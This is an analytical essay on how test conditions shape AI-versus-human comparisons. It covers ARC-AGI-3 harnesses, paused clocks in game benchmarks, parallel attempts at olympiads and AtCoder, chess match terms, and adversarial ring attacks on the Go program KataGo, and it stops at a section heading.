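A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that gives it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. Each one takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player has a few keys or can click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction time makes no difference. The score for a completed level is

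level score = (human baseline actions / player's actions)²

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. A player who needs twice as many gets 25%, unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels have more weight.

People see the grid as a coloured picture and recognise shapes at a glance. The model receives it as text, so it has the exact contents of every cell but must work out which cells belong together. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but whether the model can do this depends on the harness.

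With the Standard harness, a turn goes as follows:

1. The model receives the current grid and the record of its earlier replies.
2. It reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends with an action.
3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reply, including any notes, but discards the private reasoning.
4. On the next turn, the model has to work out again anything it did not write down.

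According to OpenAI's July 2026 description, the official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a grid takes 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

The Provider Adapter harness makes two changes: it passes the model's private reasoning to the next turn in a form ARC Prize can't read, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary (compaction) instead of deleting it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses on the semi-private games, which are not open to the public. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort setting (how much the model reasons before replying), at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared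 with $26,000 to $50,000 for the other harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

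If "none" in that row means that the model did no private reasoning, there was none to preserve, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come mainly from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. The lack of private reasoning might also explain why the model scored higher at "none" than at low effort in the Standard harness, since a model that can't reason privately may do so in its reply, which the harness keeps. OpenAI's own experiment doesn't separate the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction either, because it switched both on together for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes).

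Astra probably scored 62.7% with the Standard harness because it left games unfinished, though it could in principle have got the same score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. There are 25 public and 55 semi-private games, which would make 480 combinations at six settings. Since Astra scored close to 100% with the Provider Adapter, it seems to have left well over half of the games unfinished with the Standard harness.

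### What like for like means here

ARC Prize considers the Standard figure comparable across companies because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The model has all the information it needs and must select what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

The choice of harness matters when people compare models. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. That is still a large improvement, and none of it is due to a difference in harness.

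But the Standard harness creates equal conditions only between models. Under it, a model is like a person who forgets every thought after each move and can only leave notes. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts between moves. Nobody has tested people under the model's conditions. The Provider Adapter is probably fairer for comparing models with people, though its compaction may preserve details that a person would forget. Using it at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

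OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3, citing the 99.9% score. This is correct for the Provider Adapter results, since a test can't measure further progress once the score is that high, but there is still room to improve with the Standard harness. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

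### Is the harness part of the player?

ARC Prize's original policy was to report official scores without any special harness, because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who built the software around it. To illustrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

A less extreme case came from researchers whom ARC Prize hired to build harnesses around three of the public games. One of these harnesses, from Duke, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games, but this example suggests that a harness can carry over to some new games and fail completely on others.

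OpenAI argues for the opposite policy. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses the same settings in its products, so a test that discards the reasoning measures a system nobody uses. OpenAI sells the interface it recommends, but the argument is sound if the aim is to predict what customers will get.

A philosophical version of this argument holds that a notebook can be as much a part of someone's mind as memory is. Canaan and colleagues take it to an absurd conclusion, in which a person plays "human versus AI" while a copy of the same AI chooses all the person's moves. The opposite policy, removing every aid that looks like mere calculation, also ends in absurdity because it eventually leaves no machine to test.

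A harness is better judged by what it supplies. The replay harness supplies the answers, and the Duke harness supplied strategies that people had worked out. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter gives the model access only to its own earlier work and no information about the puzzles, so it seems reasonable to count it as part of the system. Tools that run code are harder to classify. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own maze solver and other programs for individual games. It had worked out the methods itself, but the human testers could not run code, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

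The boundary also moves over time. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside users added through prompts, and companies later built it into the language models. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will also be built into models. If memory is, the Standard harness will have to either allow it or deliberately disable it.

Unverified scores need more caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize does not normally verify self-reported scores. Without a check on private games, we can't tell from a high score whether a harness helped the model remember or gave it instructions on what to do.

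## Time limits, paused clocks and parallel attempts

Watson and AlphaStar could act faster than any person, but a large language model is usually too slow for a live game. It may take several seconds to choose one move, and by then the opponent it was aiming at has gone. Many testers therefore pause the game while the model chooses. This removes the model's handicap but also gives it unlimited time for every move, which no human player has in a live match.

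### Games that wait

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the pause helps the models. It used a shooting game, also called ROAR, with four levels of up to five minutes each. In one level, a single player collects coins under fire from gun turrets. In the others, four players cooperate, fight one another or fight in pairs. The models saw the screen and received the game's state as text.

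In the turn-based condition, the game took a step only when every model had chosen an action. In the two real-time conditions, it took a step every 250 ms or every 40 ms, whether or not the models had answered, and a character whose model was still thinking stood still. These are some of the scores on the single-player level, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Player | Median time per reply | Game waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
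|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,235 ms | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,459 ms | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 ms | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 208 ms | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Bot following fixed rules | Almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the game paused between moves, Gemini scored two and a half times as much as the simple bot. It did worse than the bot and two smaller models it had easily beaten when the game advanced every 250 ms, so the paused results alone would have been a poor guide to choosing a player for a live game.

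The drop is partly due to the rule about standing still. At 3.2 seconds per reply, Gemini acted on about one step in 13 at the slower setting, and its character froze for the other 12. A person can hold down a key and keep running while deciding what to do next. The drop would probably be smaller if the harness kept the character moving or let the model plan several steps at once. But Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on would have made the replies even slower.

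The models in the table differ in much more than speed, so the researchers also added delays to the replies of one model, Qwen 3.5 27B. The earlier experiments on game programs delayed actions in a similar way, but here the model was already slower than the game.

| Added delay | Median time per reply | Steps with a chosen action | Shots that hit | Average score, four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
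| None, game waits | – | 100% | 32% | 0.37 |
| None | 210 ms | 74% | 27% | 0.33 |
| 250 ms | 460 ms | 49% | 25% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 ms | 1,210 ms | 20% | 14% | 0.18 |
| 3,000 ms | 3,210 ms | 8% | 7% | 0.12 |

The model was the same throughout, so the delay alone must have caused the fall from 0.33 to 0.12. The slowed Qwen in the bottom row also ran at almost the same speed as Gemini, so the two can be compared. On the single-player level, with a step every 250 ms, Gemini scored 0.22 and the slowed Qwen scored 0.14, compared with 0.93 and 0.36 when the game waited. Gemini still played better, but it lost most of its lead because neither model could act often enough to benefit much from good decisions.

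Slow replies hurt less against equally slow opponents. In the level where four models fought one another, Gemini kept its lead even when the game advanced every 40 ms. Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning per move, which nearly doubled its reply time. These additions raised its score on the cooperative level when the game paused for each reply, barely raised it when the game advanced every 250 ms, and lowered it when the game advanced every 40 ms.

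Pausing the game helps little if the model plays badly anyway. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and Karthik R., 2025) tested models on ten popular 1990s games, giving them only the screen and a short description of the goals and controls. The best result was 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% in a version that paused for each action, so most of the difficulty evidently came from something other than the time pressure. These models were from early 2025. Gemini's 0.93 in ROAR suggests that newer ones can use the extra time better, although ROAR's levels are far shorter and its models also received text.

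A score from a paused game can be a reasonable measure of skill, but comparing it with the scores of people who played against a running clock is unfair to the people, because they would presumably also play better if they could pause the game before every move. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles avoid this problem because they advance only when the player moves, whether the player is a person or a model.

### Many tries in the time of one

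The questions in a written exam don't change while the contestant thinks, so a model's slowness matters only if it runs out of time. A company can get around even that limit by running many copies of the model at once.

Suppose each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

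| Chance per try (p) | 1 try | 8 tries | 32 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 97% | about 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 95% |

A model that solves a problem once in ten tries is almost certain to solve it at least once in 32. If the copies run side by side, all 32 tries take no longer than one. A student who spent 4½ hours on each try would need 144 hours. Students do try several approaches within one session, but each approach takes time away from the others.

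Over a whole exam, the effect can be larger. A system with a 50% chance of solving each of five problems solves all five about 3% of the time. If it gets eight tries at each problem and can reliably pick out a correct answer, it solves all five 98% of the time.

The difficulty is picking the right answer. If the model chooses at random among its 32 answers, its chance of being right falls back to 10%. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so extra tries usually add less than the formula predicts.

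*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) tested how a model's score at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, depended on how many programs it could submit and how it chose them. The model had ten hours to solve six problems. For each problem, it wrote many more than the 50 programs it was allowed to submit, then chose which 50 to enter. It scored 213 points, about the level of the average contestant. Choosing the 50 at random would have given about 156 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal, even without careful selection.

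A machine gains more from extra tries when it can easily tell whether a try has succeeded. In a mathematics olympiad, it must hand in one proof without confirmation that it is correct, unless it writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check. In most programming contests, the judging software quickly reports whether a program is correct. In a heuristic contest, where no perfect answer is within reach and programs compete for the best score, the machine can score each version on its own test inputs and keep the best.

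### The International Mathematical Olympiad

About 600 school students take part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each year. On each of two days, they have 4½ hours to solve three problems using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42, and full marks on a problem require a complete proof.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 |
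|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 | 42 each |
| Time | Two to three days | Two sessions of 4½ hours | Within the 4½-hour limit | A set limit, after the students had finished |
| Wording of the problems | People translated them into Lean | Official text | Official text | No translation reported |
| Graders | Two mathematicians | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI | IMO graders | IMO organisers |
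| Attempts and computing power | No figure at the time | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Google DeepMind was open about the unequal terms of its 2024 result. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard by solving four of the six problems, but they took days, and people had first translated the problems into formal language. Translators must choose how to express each problem, and some versions are easier for a machine to work with than others. In a discussion of the 2025 problems in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one participant argued that all systems working in Lean should use the same neutral translation, and that companies that did not would deserve criticism for avoiding comparison.

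By 2025, the leading systems no longer needed a translator or extra days. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's announcement that an experimental model had worked under the same rules as the students, with no tools or internet. Google's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language too. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that both systems solved the first five problems and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal.

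The models and the students had the same time limit, but they did not do the same amount of work. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* pointed out that such models often write several solutions, grade them and keep the best. It compared this to letting several students work separately and hand in only the best of their answers. Google said that Deep Think explored several solutions at once, but did not say how many.

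Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal at 13 and later the Fields Medal, described on Mastodon that month how much the format can change the difficulty. He imagined a team leader who bends the rules for six students. The leader might give them days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a form they find easier, or let them use computers and textbooks. The students might all work on one problem together, get hints when they are stuck, and submit only their best solution. If none is good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without anyone knowing it had taken part. The students would still have written everything themselves, but a team that would miss bronze under the normal rules might win gold under some of these. Tao therefore advised against comparing AI systems with students, or with each other, unless someone other than the companies had set the test conditions.

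His last example concerns unreported results. If ten companies try and only the two successful ones announce their scores, the public will overestimate how well AI systems do. Students can't withhold their scores, because the IMO publishes all of them, including zeros.

The organisers could vouch for only part of the 2025 results. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google's solutions had earned 35 points. The IMO said that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it, but that it could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people were involved, or say whether the results could be reproduced.

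OpenAI's score lacked even that confirmation, because its own graders had marked the proofs. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that official graders work from confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. It also says that no formal agreement governed how AI systems took part. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), by a volunteer who had helped set and grade the problems, calls claims of official grading misrepresentations at best and asks for an outside arbiter to set the conditions. El País' *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen people, calls the news of a medal for AI false, because the companies had never been contestants and nobody knew how much time, energy or computing power they had used.

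Calling the score itself "false" seems too strong, because the proofs were public and the IMO's graders had accepted Google's. The number of failed proofs the systems wrote along the way is still unknown.

The score also depended on an unusual set of problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the exam normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one hard problem. That problem was among the hardest in decades, while the other five were fairly manageable by IMO standards. Both systems scored 35 points without solving the hard problem.

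The 2026 result doesn't have this weakness. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, announced that their models had solved all six problems. Only seven of the 666 students solved all six. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions to the organisers within a set time.

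Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human help, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that the ban covered choosing among several solutions. This rules out a human selector like Tao's team leader, but a system could still write a hundred proofs and choose one itself. Neither company published how many attempts its system made or how much computing power it used.

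Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other leading models and reported that all four got perfect scores. If he used them as an ordinary customer would, a perfect score no longer needs an exceptional budget. But Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude, not the IMO, graded these solutions. If a grader missed a subtle flaw in a proof, a good score could be reported as perfect, so these results are weaker evidence than the official ones.

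### Programming contests

Programming contests are usually easier to check, because a computer runs every submission. Their rules on repeated attempts differ a good deal.

| Contest | Time and problems | Rule on submissions | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC finals, 2025 | 5 hours, 12 problems | Wrong ones count only in ties | OpenAI 12 solved, Google 10 | 11 solved |
| AtCoder heuristic finals, 2025 | 10 hours, 1 problem | One every 5 minutes, no penalty | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
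| AtCoder heuristic finals, 2026 | Two days, 1 problem | One every 5 minutes, none overnight | About 7 times the best human score | – |
| AtCoder algorithm finals, 2026 | 7 hours, 5 problems | Wrong ones count only in ties | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer. In 2025, 139 teams reached the finals in Baku. According to 안's report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, Saint Petersburg State University won by solving 11 of the 12 problems, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. OpenAI and Google both solved a problem that no university team had solved.

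According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last on its ninth submission. The eight failed submissions didn't affect OpenAI's ranking because no team had solved as many problems. The students competed under the same rule and could also have kept submitting. But three people with one keyboard can't work on all 12 problems at once for five hours, a restriction OpenAI's system didn't have.

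AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites some of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo each year. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 and 2026 finals and competed against the finalists in exhibition matches at both. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) sets out the rules for the first match. The finalists had ten hours to write a program for one problem and could submit a new version every five minutes. Only the last valid submission counted, and AtCoder scored it on new inputs, so a program tuned to the visible tests would gain little.

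Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). OpenAI's system had led for much of the day. Dębiak said afterwards that he was "barely alive".

The five-minute rule allowed about 120 submissions in ten hours, but this hardly limits a machine that can test thousands of versions privately and submit only the best. AtCoder runs everyone's finished program on its own servers, so no program gets a faster computer, but this doesn't restrict the computers an AI uses to write its program.

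A year later, the machine won easily. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) spread the contest over two days and stopped submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The break let people sleep, but it didn't reduce the advantage of a system that never gets tired. If the system was allowed to keep working on its program overnight, the break gave it ten extra hours. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers had also picked a problem meant to suit people.

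The size of a score gap depends on how a problem awards points, so OpenAI's score of about seven times the best human score doesn't mean its program was seven times as good. Dębiak's estimate is more informative. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's result, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

The algorithm contest gives a clearer picture of how repeated tries affected the result. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the points:

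| Problem | Points | OpenAI | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved | At least one solved it |
| B | 900 | Solved | At least one solved it |
| C | 1,500 | Solved | Nobody |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours and several tries | At least one solved it |
| E | 2,500 | Solved after nearly six hours and five wrong tries | Nobody |

The runner-up's 4,300 points can only have come from problems A, B and D. Without D and E, OpenAI would have had 3,300 points and lost. With D but not E, it would have had 5,800 and still won. The win therefore depended on solving at least one problem that the system had failed at first. Each wrong submission added five minutes to its penalty time, which is used only to break ties.

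Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said on the contest's livestream that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. He did not say how much, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it solved problem E with a few long lines of reasoning or with thousands of unsubmitted attempts. The system had no internet access.

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, did publish a computing cost of $1,300 for its agent, which took first place in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour online contest, ahead of 804 human entrants. Aliyeva (2026) reports in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* that most of this paid for use of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and that the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours.

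Organisers have begun to want stricter rules. IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) record that the committee that runs the informatics olympiad discussed inviting AI companies, and that one member cited the backlash at the IMO over the companies' lack of transparency. IOI's *IC 2026 Feb minutes* (2026) record that the committee was planning an AI competition "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025".

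### Equal hours, unknown effort

An equal time limit stops the machine from taking longer than the humans, which was a problem with the 2024 olympiad result. But it doesn't limit how much work the machine does in that time. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* reported that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars to tackle one famous mathematical problem in a few days. In one day, that many agents do as much work as a single agent would in about 27 years. This wasn't a contest, but a contest that limits only the hours would allow it.

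A win that took many attempts is still real. If calculation counted as part of Deep Blue's skill, then writing many proofs and recognising the good one should count too. The undisclosed effort matters more to people who want to know what to expect when they use the model themselves. A customer who asks once is much less likely to get a right answer than a system that tries hundreds of times, so a medal can make a model look far more reliable than it is in ordinary use.

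Computing power also can't make up for a complete lack of skill, because a model with no chance of solving a problem will fail even with a million tries. Nobody produces a correct proof several pages long by random guessing. A success in k tries suggests that the model's chance per try is not far below 1 in k. The result alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's system tried problem E ten times, which would mean its model is probably quite good at such problems, or 10,000 times, which would mean the model may almost always fail.

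The number of tries matters much less for some other results. OpenAI's loss to Dębiak in 2025 is convincing evidence that its system was not yet better than the best person at that problem, since a larger budget could only have helped it. The 2026 systems did solve problems that no finalist could solve in the time, because a correct program is correct however many wrong ones came before it. Sakana's $1,300 limits how many tries its agent could have bought.

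## Match rules: preparation, few games and untested weaknesses

In slow games such as chess and Go, neither fast reactions nor clean data can explain who wins, but the match rules can still favour the machine. Its makers may study the champion's games while the champion knows almost nothing about the program, and five or six games may be too few to show who is better. A champion facing a program for the first time also has little chance to find its weaknesses.

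### What Kasparov knew about Deep Blue

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in 1996, then lost the rematch a year later. The IBM team prepared for the rematch in secret. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, outsiders knew only two things about the new machine before the match, one of which was that IBM had remade its chess chip. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had played exhibition games around the country. IBM could study games from Kasparov's whole career, and Canaan and colleagues recount his complaint that IBM should have let him see earlier games by Deep Blue itself.

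The rules also let IBM change the program between games, so what Kasparov learned about it in one game might be out of date by the next. He could adjust too, but only while recovering from the last game.

Deep Blue's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), wrote in *Deep Blue* that they had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from Kasparov, but that "none of the Kasparov-specific preparation arose in the 1997 match". This is a good answer to the suspicion that IBM won by preparing specifically for Kasparov, but a weaker one to his own complaint that he had nothing to study.

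The preparation may also have helped Deep Blue even if the prepared moves were never played, if fear of them drove Kasparov out of the positions he knew best. He chose openings he rarely played, such as moving a pawn one square on the first move of the third game, partly to get the machine away from its stored moves. Deep Blue also had plenty of general opening knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu list its use of a database of grandmaster games among the main reasons for its success, alongside its chips, parallel search and method of evaluating positions. In the sixth and deciding game, Deep Blue played a knight sacrifice from its opening book, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

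Nerves probably hurt him as well. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon showed he could have drawn, and the extra half point would have tied the match. A player who assumes that the machine has calculated every possibility may stop looking for a way to save the game. Canaan and colleagues see no sensible way to offset this by changing the machine, since adding random errors to imitate stress would defeat the purpose of building a strong program.

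### Kramnik's better terms

Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, got much better terms when he played the commercial program Deep Fritz in Bonn in 2006. He received a copy of the program before the match and could practise against it. During the games, he could also see its opening book on a screen while the program was still playing from it. These terms come close to what Canaan and colleagues suggest would be fair when a program has been tuned to a particular opponent. They would let the person review many of the program's games, get a summary of the openings it plays most, or even inspect its code.

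Kramnik still lost 4–2 without winning a game. In the second game, he overlooked a checkmate in one move when he could have drawn, a mistake that no amount of access to the program would have prevented. Chess programs had improved a great deal in the nine years since Kasparov's match, so we can't infer from Kramnik's defeat how much the same terms would have helped Kasparov. But the defeat makes unequal preparation a poor explanation for machine wins in chess from then on.

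### What five games can show

Suppose a machine has probability p of winning each game, with no draws. It wins all n games with probability p^n. The lowest value of p that a clean sweep does not rule out, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes the sweep a 5% event:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For five games this gives 0.549, so a 5–0 win is compatible with a machine that wins only about 55% of its games, equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo points. This is the one-sided calculation, which sets only a lower limit on the winner's strength. Researchers more often report the two-sided version, which puts that limit at 48%. By that standard, a 5–0 win does not show that the machine is the better player.

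The same method gives these limits for some well-known results:

| Match | Result | Lowest win chance not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | 2–0 | 22% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 34% |
| AlphaGo against Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | 37% |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, 2018 | 5–0 | 55% |
| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa together, 2018 | 10–0 | 74% |

These limits show only how little the match proves by itself. They are not estimates of how good the machines were. After a 5–0 win, the best guess of the machine's win rate is well above 55%, and other evidence, such as AlphaGo's later results, can settle what the match leaves open.

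Deep Blue's win was far less decisive. Three of the six games were drawn, and Deep Blue won two of the other three. If it and Kasparov had been equally strong, it would still have won at least two of those three games half the time. The match was good evidence that a machine could play at the champion's level, but almost no evidence that it was better than Kasparov.

Playing more games reduces uncertainty slowly. In the early 1990s, IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. A win rate over 40 games has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so either side could still have been clearly stronger. A machine with a true win rate of 60% must play roughly 150 games to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the same 95% level, that it wins more than half.

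All this arithmetic assumes that p stays the same from game to game, but p may change if the opponent is learning. MaNa lost five games to AlphaStar and then won the sixth. Playing more games of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of p, but only for the kind of play in those games.

### A losing pattern in Go

AlphaGo's successors soon became so strong that the length of a match against people no longer mattered much. One of them is KataGo, a free program by the American computer scientist David Wu. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network while planning its moves. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

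In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The adversary's winning pattern goes roughly like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo fails to defend the ring while it still can, and loses all of it at once.

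KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well above the best human players. A visit is one step of KataGo's search through possible continuations. Raising the setting to 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, helped only a little, and KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

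The adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. By the Elo formula, that win rate would put it about 600 points above KataGo and make it the strongest Go player in the world. But KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a circle that a single scale of strength can't represent. A high rating earned against normal opponents therefore doesn't guarantee success against an unusual one.

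People can use the pattern too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo unconnected to his team. At 95% confidence, that result rules out a win chance below about 72%. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically any person or machine.

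Some other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any extra training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that top players almost never beat. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and others have since used the ring against several more programs.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, that started from positions with a ring in progress. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network searching only 32 visits per move. But the adversary began winning again, with a slightly different ring, after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program.

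*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained a new attacker against each finished defence. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same work.

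| Defending program | Defender's visits per move | Games won by a newly trained ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| As above | 65,536 | 27% |
| Newer attacks added to the training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
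| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time, but they do show that none of the defences removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also found a fault that doesn't involve a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally take one back. An attack using this fault won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

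The defences helped somewhat. Attacks took more compute, and extra search protected the program better than before. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking any fixed attack also took little compute, but the next variant got through, even though the variants look much the same to a person and are no harder for a person to defend against.

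Researchers disagree about the cause. In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. The shortcut would be right more than 99.9% of the time, and rings are so rare in training that the network was under little pressure to learn a better method. He was more than 70% confident of this explanation, and thought the type of network was partly responsible. The transformer's losses make it less likely that network type is a cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never explore positions that neither side would choose.

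A mixed design may do somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network, tested the hybrid in 720 games against the original adversary, and reported better handling of such patterns. But an old attack is an easier test than a new one, and Tseng and colleagues describe a similar hybrid as more robust yet still vulnerable. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a defence that withstands a newly trained attacker.

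### Two stones for the world's best player

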